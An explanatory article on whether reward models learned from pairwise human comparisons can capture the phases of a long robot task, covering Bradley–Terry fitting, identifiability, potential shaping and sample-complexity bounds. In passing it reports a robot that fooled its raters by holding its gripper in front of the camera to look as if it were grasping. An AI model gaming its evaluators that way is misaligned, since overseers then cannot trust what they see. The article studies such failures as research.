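# Can reward models trained only on pairwise human comparisons learn the phases of a long task?

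## Reward models, pairwise comparisons and task phases

A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour. It is used mainly in reinforcement learning, where an agent (a program acting in a real or simulated environment) receives a numerical reward after each step. The agent adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more reward in total. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg have no built-in score, and it is unclear how to write a suitable reward as a function of a robot's sensor readings. However, people can usually tell which of two attempts went better. A pairwise comparison records one such judgement. With enough comparisons, engineers can train a reward model to predict the judgements and use its scores as the reward.

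Long tasks complicate learning from pairwise comparisons because they have phases. To put a cup on a shelf, for example, a robot must reach the cup, grasp it, and then place it. Each phase has its own sub-goal, and later phases depend on earlier ones. A person comparing two attempts only presses a key for left or right and doesn't identify the phases, so anything the model learns about them has to come from those choices.

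### From choices to rewards

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the version of the procedure that much later work follows. Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts and trains on the reward model's current predictions. A sampler picks pairs from the agent's behaviour and sends them to a person to compare. The reward model is refitted to the comparisons collected so far.

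Each item in a pair is either a run, which is one complete attempt at the task, or a clip, which is a short stretch cut from a run. The person picks one, calls a tie, or says they can't tell, in which case the pair is dropped from the data. While the person compares whole items, the reward model takes a single step (what the agent observed and what it did) and outputs one number. The sum of these numbers over the whole item is its predicted return.

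Write $R_A$ and $R_B$ for the predicted returns of items A and B. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, converts them into a probability that the person prefers A:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

The log-odds of choosing A equal the difference between the two returns. The Elo system in chess similarly estimates how likely one player is to beat another from the gap between their ratings.

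Suppose the model gives A a return of 2 and B a return of 1. Then $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ about 2.72, so the predicted chance that the person picks A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. Training uses the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if they picked B. A tie counts as half a vote for each, which pulls the two returns together. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss over the whole dataset.

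The formula uses only the difference between returns, so returns of 102 and 101 also give 0.73. More generally, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models. The comparisons therefore don't determine the zero point of the scale. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero and a fixed spread.

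The label applies to a clip's summed reward, which matters more for learning phases. Suppose clip A shows the gripper hovering for a second and then closing around the cup, and the rater prefers A. The loss has the same slope with respect to the predicted reward of every step in A, so training pushes up the predicted reward equally for each hovering step and each grasping step. Because a single comparison doesn't identify which moment led to the rater's choice, the model has to learn the difference from other pairs, in which hovering appears in the rejected clips.

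The order of steps within a clip doesn't affect the clip's total reward if the reward for each step depends on that step alone. Christiano and colleagues note in a footnote that their formula doesn't discount later rewards (count them for less), which amounts to treating the rater as indifferent to when things happen in the clip. They add that other choices would be reasonable, and that when the agent can't observe everything, one could use a history-dependent reward, which also depends on earlier observations.

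Raters make mistakes at some steady rate however obvious the answer is, but the formula alone predicts near-certainty when the gap is large enough. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This lowers the prediction for the pair above from 0.73 to 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95.

Some preferences don't fit any score. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, give the example of someone who judges a robot on position, speed and stability, and prefers whichever option is better on two of the three. This person can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can match all three preferences. Pooling the choices of several people can produce the same kind of cycle even when each person is consistent. Asking whether a reward model has learned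 the phases assumes that some score fits the choices reasonably well, which is worth checking with a mixed group of raters.

### The 2017 experiments

Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs. Christiano and colleagues used short clips, which lasted 1.5 seconds in the simulated robot tasks and 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds, in the Atari video games. They collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work, with less than ten times the human effort. Contractors took an average of three to five seconds per comparison.

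On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 labels per task came close to the performance of an agent trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human labels per game. The agents learned a good deal in most games and matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning in some. In Qbert, an agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, and the authors suggest that short clips of that game may be confusing to judge.

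In the best-known result, a simulated hopping robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that the researchers supplied in under an hour. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that the agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which produced a less elegant flip.

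A backflip has something like phases (take-off, rotation and landing), but it is short enough that a rater can probably see most of it in one clip. Putting a cup on a shelf takes longer, so a clip of a second and a half will seldom show both the reaching and the placing.

The obvious remedy is a longer clip, and Christiano and colleagues did test clip length. They found that a longer clip was significantly more helpful than a shorter one, though significantly less helpful per frame. Raters spent most of their time on very short clips working out what was happening. Past a certain length, the time they needed grew roughly in line with the length of the clip, and the team used the shortest length at which that held. Single frames did much worse than clips in the robot tasks, and the team estimated that matching the clip results with single frames would have taken significantly more comparisons.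 They chose the clip length to make the most of raters' time on tasks such as running and hopping, where any two seconds look much the same, so their choice doesn't show that two seconds is long enough for a task whose parts differ.

The instructions for the Atari games also told contractors, "Don't worry about how the agent got into the situation it is in". They were not to favour a clip because the agent had more lives left or had reached a more advanced level. That is sensible if the reward is meant to reflect only what happens in the clip. In the cup example, though, a rater following this instruction would have to ignore that one robot is already holding the cup and the other hasn't found it yet.

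Even so, the learned rewards captured some information about progress. In the robot tasks, agents trained with 1,400 synthetic labels, which a program generated from the true reward, did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward itself. The team tentatively suggested that the learned reward favoured behaviour that usually comes before high reward, as well as the high-reward moments themselves. In the driving game Enduro, where the score depends on overtaking, human raters tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and the resulting agent beat the one trained on the game's own score.

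The procedure has changed little since. *STAIR* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2025), which covers robot tasks with several phases, trains its reward model on clips with the same formula and the same loss. By contrast, the usual reward model for language models, as Lambert describes it, reads a prompt and a complete answer and outputs a single number, typically at the last token. There are no step scores to add up, so the output cannot show phases. In robotics, *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) still uses comparisons between runs, but combines them with numerical progress labels, which record how much of the task is complete at each moment.

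### Four meanings of "learning the phases"

People who say that a reward model has learned the phases of a task may mean any of four things.

- **Boundaries**: where one phase ends and the next begins. At which frame has the robot stopped reaching for the cup and started grasping it?
- **Order**: which phase must come before which. The robot can't properly place a cup that it hasn't grasped.
- **Partial credit**: how much incomplete work is worth. Is a robot that grasps the cup and then stalls two thirds of the way to success, or nowhere?
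- **Quality within a phase**: what counts as doing that part well, such as a firm grip as against one that lets the cup tilt.

Luan and colleagues give a formal version of most of this. They treat a task as a chain of stages and assign each state a probability of belonging to each stage. Cutting a run into phases then means finding the most likely assignment, subject to a rule that the stage number starts at one, never goes down and never skips. The assignment supplies the boundaries and the rule supplies the order. For analysis they also split the reward in two:

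$$r(s,a)=r_{\text{stage}}(s)+r_{\text{sa}}(s,a)$$

Here $s$ is the state and $a$ is the action. The term $r_{\text{stage}}$ is the average reward of the state's phase, which is close to partial credit. The term $r_{\text{sa}}$ measures quality within a phase, meaning how much better or worse this step is than that average.

The rule that the stage number never goes down is a simplification, because a robot can lose progress by dropping an object. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cup that slips from the gripper and falls back onto the table. There is obviously less progress than just before the drop, but it is hard to say how much remains. When assigning partial credit, the direction of change is therefore easier to judge than the amount.

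A model can get some of these right and others wrong. Nie and colleagues trained one version of their model further using only judgements of direction within a run, such as "less progress now than before the drop". On test runs that contained a loss of progress, it satisfied such relations 59% of the time, more often than the versions trained on progress labels, with or without these judgements. Yet its output varied by only about 0.002 within a run, on a scale from 0 to 1, so it showed almost nothing about how much progress had changed and would give an agent very little guidance.

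A reward model can misplace the boundaries between phases even when everything else looks fine, and the fault may lie in the labels. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. A reward model fitted to choices made from that camera angle would misplace the start of the grasp because it predicted its raters accurately.

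Two hypothetical reward models for the cup task illustrate partial credit. The even model gives 1 point each for reaching, grasping and placing. The all-or-nothing model gives 3 points for placing and none for reaching or grasping.

| Pair of runs | Even model | All-or-nothing model |
|---|---|---|
| Places the cup vs never reaches it | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Grasps, then stalls vs never reaches it | 0.88 | 0.50 |
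| Places the cup vs grasps, then stalls | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The figures are the Bradley–Terry probabilities that a person prefers the first run in each pair. If the dataset holds only complete successes and complete failures, the two models predict it equally well, and more data of that kind will not distinguish them. Adding runs that stall halfway will, provided that raters value getting halfway, which they may well do. When Luan and colleagues showed people pairs of clips of a robot opening a window and asked which did more for the goal, the raters clearly favoured clips from later in the run. Raters following the 2017 Atari instructions should show a much weaker preference for later clips, so the same two clips could provide information about partial credit under one set of instructions and almost none under another.

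A reward model can learn the phases of a task only if the comparisons contain information about them, which depends on what the raters saw and what they were asked. The model must also be able to represent that information. A memoryless reward, which depends only on the current state and action, gives the same score to a cup the robot has just placed on the shelf and one that was already there, if the two scenes look alike.

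## Choosing between whole runs and short clips

Raters can compare short clips or whole runs. Clips take less time to judge but seldom show more than one phase. A whole run includes the outcome, but the rater makes only one choice for perhaps hundreds of steps. The two also differ in what a reward model could learn from them, however many comparisons of either kind are collected.

A property of the reward is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which properties are identifiable from several kinds of data, including pairwise comparisons, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They looked for changes to the reward that leave every predicted choice the same. If two rewards differ only by such a change, no dataset of that kind can distinguish them, and training could produce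 either.

Their results hold under idealised conditions. The environment has finitely many states and is fully observable. The reward is memoryless, depending at most on the current state, the action and the next state. Raters choose by comparing returns, and their choices are exactly as noisy or noiseless as the model assumes. "Unlimited data" means that raters judge every possible pair over and over, which gives the exact frequency of each choice. Real datasets are finite, and how fast the estimates improve with more labels is a separate problem.

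### Clips of every length

Skalse and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.8) that if raters compare clips of all lengths and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur in the environment. Only impossible steps, such as a cup jumping from the floor to the shelf, can have arbitrary rewards, and those rewards have no effect in that environment.

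The proof is short. Their version of the formula multiplies returns by a number $\beta$, which measures how reliable the rater is (a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes). Now compare a clip of one step with an empty clip, whose return is zero. If the one-step clip wins a share $p$ of the choices, its reward is

$$r=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $\beta=1$, a grasping step that wins 73% of the time has a reward of about 1, and a step that wins half the time has a reward of 0.

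Nobody can sensibly compare one step with an empty clip, but the argument doesn't require that comparison. A rater could instead compare a clip with the same clip plus one more step, since without discounting the two returns differ by exactly the reward of the extra step. The argument does require clips of different lengths and raters who value the extra step correctly. People probably don't do this reliably. If one clip shows a grasp and the other shows the same grasp followed by a second of stillness, one rater may ignore the extra second and another may mark it down as dawdling.

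People also may not judge a clip by adding up the rewards in it, which is partly why *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole runs. The paper acknowledges that whole runs make it harder to work out which steps led to the preference, a problem that shorter clips resolve. But it cites a 2022 study by Knox and colleagues, in which people's choices between clips followed regret (roughly, how far the behaviour fell short of the best available) more closely than summed reward. If raters choose this way, the formula above recovers something other than the reward.

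### Whole runs

Comparisons between whole runs fix less, because they leave room for potential shaping. To shape a reward, pick a function $\Phi$, called the potential, that assigns a number to every state, and add the change in potential to each step:

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount rate, the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. The state in which a run ends must have a potential of zero.

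The cup task shows how this affects comparisons. We assume that there is no discounting ($\gamma=1$) and that every run starts with no phase completed and eventually ends. Reward A gives 3 for placing the cup and nothing for anything else, like the all-or-nothing model above. Reward B adds potential shaping to A, where the potential is the number of phases completed so far and falls to zero when the run ends.

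On a successful run, reaching the cup raises the potential from 0 to 1, so B gives a reward of 1. Grasping the cup raises the potential from 1 to 2, so B gives another 1. Placing it earns the 3 points from A but also ends the run, which drops the potential from 2 to 0, so B gives 3 − 2 = 1. If the robot instead stops after grasping, the final step earns nothing from A and loses the 2 points of potential. B's rewards are then 1, 1 and −2, which add up to zero, the same total as A's.

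Reward C gives 1 for each finished phase and deducts nothing, like the even model. The table lists the rewards for reaching, grasping and the final step, with totals in bold.

| Run | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches, grasps, places | 0, 0, 3: **3** | 1, 1, 1: **3** | 1, 1, 1: **3** |
| Reaches, grasps, stops | 0, 0, 0: **0** | 1, 1, −2: **0** | 1, 1, 0: **2** |
| Reaches, stops | 0, 0: **0** | 1, −1: **0** | 1, 0: **1** |
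| Stops without reaching | 0: **0** | 0: **0** | 0: **0** |

A and B give every whole run the same total, so they predict the same choice for every pair of whole runs. This would be true of any other potential that is zero at the start and the end. When the steps of a run are added up, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the end points survive:

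$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)=0$$

This guarantee does not hold for a clip from the middle of a run. If a rater compares a clip that shows only the grasp with one in which the robot idles, both clips score 0 under A, so the predicted chance that the rater picks the grasp is 0.50. Under B the grasp scores 1 and idling scores 0, so the chance is 0.73. Enough comparisons of these two clips would show which reward fits the rater.

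Whole runs can separate C from A if they stop at different phases, just as stalled runs separated the even model from the all-or-nothing one. But they can't separate C from a reward that stays at zero until the run ends and then gives one point for each completed phase, because both give every run the same total. Whole runs can therefore show how much reward partial completion should get, but not when in the run the robot should get it. Of the four meanings of learning the phases, they can settle partial credit but can leave the boundaries invisible in the step-by-step scores.

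Theorem 3.9 of Skalse and colleagues is the general version. Bradley–Terry choices between whole runs determine the reward, except for potential shaping that gives every starting state the same potential and except for steps that no run can reach. If every run is compared with one reference run, the log-odds give the differences in return, so every return is known apart from one shared constant. The rest of the proof shows that shifting all returns by the same constant corresponds exactly to potential shaping of this kind. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also uses these return differences, but to work towards bounds for finite data.

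Replacing the comparisons with numerical scores would not help much. In Theorem 3.7, the same team considers someone who observes the exact return of every whole run. These returns determine the shared constant, but adding any potential that is zero at the start leaves them unchanged. The timing of the reward is lost because both kinds of label cover the whole run.

Varying the starting point helps more. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest thinking of the potential as credit assigned to a state and subtracted from the total of every run that starts there. Suppose some runs start with the cup already in the gripper, where the potential is 2. Placing the cup from there earns 3 under A but 1 under B. If a rater compares a full successful run with this shorter one, the predicted chance of choosing the full run is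 0.50 under A and 0.88 under B. Starting some runs partway through the task can therefore separate rewards that look identical from a single starting point. The rater would have to judge only what happens within each run, much as the 2017 Atari raters were instructed to do.

Clips can also leave out needed information if they come only from the middle of runs. B and C give the same rewards for reaching, grasping and placing, and differ only at the step where an unfinished run stops. Compared with an idle clip, a clip that includes the robot stopping after a grasp would score −2 under B and 0 under C, so the probability that the rater prefers it would be 0.12 under B and 0.50 under C. Without such clips, or whole runs that stop early, the rater's choices can show that grasping is good but not whether a grasp has any value when the cup never reaches the shelf.

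### Why mistakes are informative

In theory, a rater who sometimes errs is a better source of data than one who never does, because the rate of mistakes shows how much better one run is than another. Suppose one run grasps the cup and then stops, and another never reaches it. An error-free rater who gives the grasp any positive value picks the first run every time, whether the grasp is worth 0.1 or 10, so these choices show only which run is better. Under the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta=1$, a rater picks the first run 52% of the time if the grasp is worth 0.1, and more than 99.99% of the time if it is worth 10.

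In Theorems 3.10 and 3.11, Skalse and colleagues show that error-free choices between clips stay the same when all rewards are multiplied by the same positive number. In some environments, the choices also stay the same under any change that keeps the rewards of individual steps in the same order and keeps zeros at zero. How precisely the choices determine the rewards depends on which clips are possible in the environment. In one of their examples, there are two actions, and doing the second once is worth as much as doing the first twice in a row. The rater's tie between those two clips fixes the ratio of the rewards, so only the common multiplier remains undetermined.

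Error-free choices between whole runs cannot reveal whether the reward has been multiplied by a positive constant or changed by the same potential shaping that noisy choices miss. The theorem establishes only this minimum ambiguity. According to the paper, other changes to the reward also go undetected in some environments.

Multiplying every reward by the same unknown positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but losing the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards can. Suppose a success is worth 3, a failure is worth 0, and grasping the cup and then stopping is worth either 1 or 2. The outcomes rank the same in both cases, so error-free comparisons of individual runs can't distinguish them. The best policy can still differ. Suppose a careful policy always grasps and stops, while a bold one places the cup half the time and otherwise knocks it away and scores 0. The bold policy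 averages 1.5, which is better than the careful one if the grasp is worth 1 and worse if it is worth 2. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues single out noiseless comparisons as insufficient for finding the best policy when outcomes involve chance.

Counting which policy's runs win more often doesn't solve this either. If the grasp is worth 1 and the bold policy succeeds only 40% of the time, it still averages 1.2, yet it loses 60% of error-free comparisons with the careful policy. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) constructs a similar case, in which raters who always pick the higher return favour the worse policy on average. With Bradley–Terry noise, the bold policy wins 51% of comparisons in the cup example, but this is partly luck. In the *Sign-SZPO* example, logistic noise also produces a majority for the better policy, but only above a certain threshold. Estimating the returns from the comparison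 frequencies and then averaging them is safer than counting wins.

Raters could also be asked to choose between gambles, for example between a guaranteed grasp-and-stop and a coin flip that gives success or failure. Skalse and colleagues prove that error-free choices between all such gambles determine the reward up to potential shaping, a positive multiplier and the rewards on unreachable steps. These choices recover the relative sizes of the gaps without relying on raters' mistakes. But they are harder to make than a left-or-right comparison, and the theorem assumes that people weigh outcomes exactly by their probabilities.

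How much information mistakes carry depends heavily on the shape of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues stress. A rater who makes only the random mistakes that Christiano and colleagues allowed for picks the better run 95% of the time, however large the gap between the runs, so the frequencies again give only the order. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to those frequencies would give 2.9 for every gap, including the gap between the best and worst of three runs, which should equal the sum of the two smaller gaps.

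Recovering the scale of the reward also requires knowing how noisy the rater is. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), which studies several experts of varying reliability, proves that the choices depend only on the product of the noise parameter $\beta$ and the difference in return, so doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ gives the same predictions. The ratio between the values of a grasp and a placement stays the same, which is enough for most questions about phases. The proof also requires that a chain of compared pairs connect any two runs. If raters never compared a success with a failure, the gap between the two groups would stay unknown.

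### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues treat leftover ambiguity as harmless for a given use if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in that use.

Finding the best policy in the same environment passes this test. Potential shaping changes every policy's average return by the same amount, the average potential of the starting states, so the best policy stays the best, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. The ranking of the other policies stays the same too, which matters because reinforcement learning often stops short of the best one. If an engineer only wants a robot that puts cups on shelves, and has enough computing time, it makes no difference whether whole-run comparisons produce A or B.

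A and B have the same best policy, but a robot may learn it much more slowly from A. Suppose an untrained robot completes each phase by luck one time in ten. Under A, it gets a reward in about one run in a thousand, because it must complete all three phases. Under B, it gets its first point in about one run in ten. Training on A may therefore take so long that the project fails. Whole-run comparisons give no reason to prefer B to A, so the reward model's architecture and the details of the optimisation determine which one training produces.

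Monitoring also fails the test. Engineers may want to plot the score during a run to see which phase is going wrong, or to stop a robot that isn't making progress. After a grasp, the running total is 2 under B and 0 under A, and if the robot then stops, B's total drops back to 0 at the last step. An engineer who read A's flat line as a lack of progress, or B's drop as a dropped cup, would be mistaken, because whole-run comparisons don't justify reading either curve as a record of the phases.

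Rewards A and B fit the raters' comparisons of whole runs equally well, but changing the discount rate can give them different best policies. Suppose the raters don't discount, but engineers train the robot with $\gamma=0.9$. The robot is holding the cup. An attempt to place it succeeds half the time, and a failed attempt ends the run. Under A, the attempt is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Waiting shrinks this gain by a tenth per step, so the robot should try at once. Under B, the attempt is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5. Waiting shrinks this loss, so the robot should hold the cup for as long as possible.

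Skalse and Abate prove a general result of this sort. They study rewards inferred from an agent's behaviour, but the theorem covers any data that potential shaping leaves unchanged. If such data come from one discount rate and engineers then use another, the learned reward is not guaranteed to have the right optimal policy, however close the two rates are (unless actions don't affect what happens next). In their example, an agent can go straight to a goal or pass through a middle state. Adding $\gamma_1 X$ to the reward for entering the middle state and subtracting $X$ from the reward for leaving it has no net effect at discount rate $\gamma_1$. At $\gamma_2$ it changes the value of the detour by $(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)X$, and $X$ can be arbitrarily large. The starting potential is zero, so the example also applies to whole-run comparisons.

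This is a worst case. With rates of 0.99 and 0.95 and an $X$ of 2, the change is only 0.08, which would alter few decisions. The danger grows with the size of the potentials that training produces, which whole-run comparisons do not limit.

Changing how runs end causes a similar problem. B works because it subtracts the points it gave when an unfinished run stops. If the robot trained with a time limit and then works without one, it can grasp the cup, keep its 2 points and never reach the final step, where they would be subtracted. A new environment may also contain steps that no training run could have reached, such as a glass cup shattering, and the comparisons don't constrain the rewards for those steps.

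Changes in how the world responds to actions are less of a concern for rewards learned from comparisons than for rewards inferred from an agent's policy. Potential shaping preserves the best policy whatever the dynamics, as long as the discount rate and the rules for ending runs stay the same. For rewards inferred from a policy, Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid on which an agent often drifts diagonally. Two rewards can agree on average there but favour opposite directions on a grid without slipping. Comparisons avoid that particular ambiguity because the rater sees where the agent ended up, and the reward can depend on it.

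Restricting the reward model's inputs can also reduce the ambiguity. Many models take only the current state and action. If a grasp sometimes fails, such a model can't add a point exactly when the potential rises, because its inputs don't show whether the grasp worked. Skalse and colleagues note that the restriction usually removes some potential shaping but not all of it, and removes none when each action has only one possible outcome. They also point out that the restriction amounts to assuming that the true reward ignores the next state. Any reduction in ambiguity therefore comes from that assumption, not from extra evidence from the raters.

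### Clips of one fixed length

Theorem 3.8 assumes clips of every length, but in practice clips are often all the same length. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when clips have a minimum or maximum length, though part of the answer for a single fixed length is easy to work out.

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every step raises the total reward of every $L$-step clip by $cL$. The difference in total reward between two clips of equal length stays the same, so comparing them cannot reveal the constant.

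If the agent can pause in any state, and raters compare every possible clip of that length without discounting, their comparisons leave only the constant undetermined. Suppose a change to the reward adds the same total, $K$, to every clip of $L$ steps. A clip of only pauses in one state has $L$ identical steps, so each pause must gain $K/L$. In a clip with one other step and $L-1$ pauses before or after it, the pauses gain all but $K/L$ of the total, so the other step must also gain $K/L$. Every step therefore gains the same amount. Equal-length clips can thus separate A from B, as the comparison of a grasp with idling suggested.

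The constant is harmless if every run has the same number of steps, because it then adds the same amount to each run. It matters if the agent can prolong a run or end it. Suppose we add 0.1 per step to reward C, in a task that ends when the robot places the cup or after 100 steps. A robot that places the cup at step 30 gets 3 + 3 = 6, but one that grasps the cup and holds it until step 100 gets 2 + 10 = 12, so the robot gets more reward by not finishing the task. If the constant is −0.1 instead, placing the cup at step 40 gives 3 − 4 = −1. A robot that can end the run after one step gets −0.1, so it does better by giving up.

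Skalse and Abate observe that with discounting, adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step is a form of potential shaping, with a potential of $c/(\gamma-1)$ in every state. The constant is therefore harmless in tasks that never end. If a run can end, the potential must be zero in the final state, and the equivalence fails. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to a mean of zero, which picks one value of the constant by convention. The raters' choices are not evidence that this value is right for a task in which the robot decides when to stop. Comparing clips only within the same phase would be worse, since each phase could then have its own constant.

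Most later identifiability results address other questions. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) applies the approach of Skalse and colleagues to tasks with several objectives, where each comparison has four possible answers. It describes all the rewards that produce the same pattern of answers, then examines what guarantees remain. The general question about clip length still seems to be open, including when the agent can't pause or the dataset covers only some of the possible clips.

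In the meantime, engineers can combine the two kinds of data. Skalse and colleagues prove that two data sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone whenever each rules out reward functions that the other permits. Equal-length clips and whole runs meet this condition. Clips show whether a grasp is worth something at the moment it happens, which whole runs can't. Whole runs of different lengths reveal the constant, and those that stop at different phases show whether the robot keeps its credit for an unfinished task. For a task with phases, it therefore makes sense to collect mostly clips, to save raters' time, and to add some whole runs, including some deliberately stopped early.

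## Estimating how many comparisons are needed

Suppose a run has 200 steps and three phases, and an engineer wants to know where the two boundaries fall. The 199 gaps between steps give 199 × 198 / 2 = 19,701 ways to place two boundaries. Identifying the right one takes $\log_2 19{,}701$, or about 14.3 bits. A comparison with two possible answers provides at most 1 bit, so no method can guarantee finding both boundaries with fewer than 15 comparisons.

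Rater mistakes raise this minimum. If a rater is wrong 27% of the time, the Bradley–Terry rate for runs one point apart, each answer supplies at most 0.16 bits, so the engineer needs about 90 comparisons. With a 5% error rate, the engineer needs 20.

A thousand runs should need fewer than a thousand times as many comparisons as one run, because runs share structure. For example, the grasp begins when the gripper closes on the cup, and a model that learns this rule can place the boundary in every run. The comparisons only have to identify the rule, and choosing among a million candidate rules takes about 20 bits, however many runs there are. Engineers can also often accept less precise boundaries. Placing each boundary to the nearest ten steps leaves 171 possibilities per run, or about 7 bits.

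The count can also be far too low, because it assumes that every answer gives information about the phase boundaries. Comparisons of whole runs, for example, would not show when in a run the reward arrives, no matter how many were collected. Counting bits gives only a minimum, so finding a sufficient number requires a theorem about how quickly the errors in a fitted reward shrink as comparisons are added.

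### A favourable bound

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask whether labels on whole runs require far more data than labels on every step. They start with numerical labels. One policy has produced a fixed dataset of runs, and each run comes with its total reward, between 0 and 1. The engineer fits a memoryless reward so that the predicted step rewards add up to these totals as closely as possible. Theorem 1 says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the fitted reward satisfies the following for every policy $\pi$:

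$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

- $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true average return and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is its average return under the fitted reward.
- $H$ is the number of steps in a run, and $n$ is the number of labelled runs.
- $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate rewards, one of which must be the true one.
- $C$ measures coverage. For each step of the run, and each state and action possible there, divide how often $\pi$ visits that state and action by how often the dataset's policy does. $C$ is the largest of these ratios.
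- The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant.

Solving for $n$ shows that halving the error takes four times as many runs, and doubling the length of the runs takes eight times as many. Doubling the number of candidates adds only a little, because $n$ grows with the logarithm of that number, just as choosing among a million rules takes only 20 bits.

The formula is no use for planning how much data to collect. With 200 steps, a coverage ratio of 10, a million candidates, a 5% chance of failure and an error of 0.1, it gives about 134 billion runs, before multiplying by the hidden constant. The 2017 robot experiments needed 700 comparisons. Bounds of this kind hold for even the hardest task that meets the assumptions, and most tasks are much easier.

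$C$ can stay small on a long task because it compares single steps rather than whole runs. Suppose that at each of 200 steps the dataset's policy picks one of two actions at random, and that the state is just the step number. A policy that always picks the better action takes it twice as often as the dataset's policy, so $C$ is 2. But the full run this policy produces appears in the data on average only once in $2^{200}$ runs, so a bound that depended on coverage of whole runs would be useless here.

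Learning from whole-run labels still takes more labels than learning from step labels. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* uses a task like this one to prove a lower bound. The better action at each step is worth a small amount $\Delta$ more than the other, and the label on a run is either 0 or 200, with an average equal to the run's true value. Choosing the better action at one step therefore raises the probability of the high label by only $\Delta/200$. Detecting a difference 200 times smaller takes roughly 40,000 times as many labels as would be needed with equally noisy labels on the step itself. This is a large increase, but it grows with the square of the run's length rather than exponentially.

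### Why errors can't keep cancelling

It isn't obvious that coverage of single steps is enough. Fitting makes the error in each run's total reward small on the dataset, but errors on individual steps can cancel within a run. If a model overvalued approaching the cup from the left by 1 point and undervalued a quick placement by 1 point, it would still predict the right total for every run that combined the two. It would then overvalue a new policy that approached from the left but placed the cup slowly.

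The paper's main technical result, the change of trajectory measure lemma, limits this. Suppose that in the runs, the robot approaches a cup from the left or the right, picks it up, and then places it quickly or slowly. How the robot came to hold the cup doesn't affect what happens next, so all four combinations appear in the data. For the errors to cancel in all four, both approaches must have the same error, $c$, and both placements must have an error of $-c$. The errors then also cancel under any new policy that mixes the same approaches and placements.

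Jia and colleagues apply this argument at every step. States where the error before or after varies widely must be rare in the dataset, and they are at most $C$ times as common under the new policy. Runs that avoid these states keep a small error from start to finish. The average squared error on the new policy's runs is therefore at most about $H^3C$ times the average on the dataset's runs.

The leftover $c$ is potential shaping, since it moves $c$ points of reward from after the grasp to before it. Theorem 1 therefore does not determine the timing of the reward, and rewards A and B from the cup example both satisfy it.

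### From totals to comparisons

Theorem 4 extends the result to Bradley–Terry comparisons between whole runs, bounding the error in the difference between two runs' returns. The bound has the same general form, but it uses the worse of two policies' coverage ratios and has an extra factor of $V e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the largest possible return. Raising $V$ from 1 to 3 multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 27,000, because raters make fewer informative mistakes when the gaps in return are large. Jia and colleagues attribute this exponential dependence to the Bradley–Terry model, not to a weakness in their proof.

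The guarantee assumes that the reward is memoryless and that the true reward is among the candidates. If the raters care about something that the model can't express, more comparisons won't remove the error. The guarantee also depends on coverage. If no run in the dataset stalls after grasping, $C$ is infinite for a policy that does, and the theorem gives no guarantee about that policy's return. Training may pick any policy, so the simplest version of the method needs data that cover all of them well. A more cautious version needs good coverage of only the best policy. It evaluates each policy under an unfavourable reward that still fits the data, which discourages the agent from behaviour that the data don't cover.

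### Getting step rewards from outcomes

Jia and colleagues also analyse a way to turn outcomes into step rewards. For any policy $\mu$, the advantage of an action is the average return from taking it and then following $\mu$, minus the average return from following $\mu$ all along. Engineers can estimate it by letting $\mu$ finish the task many times from the same point.

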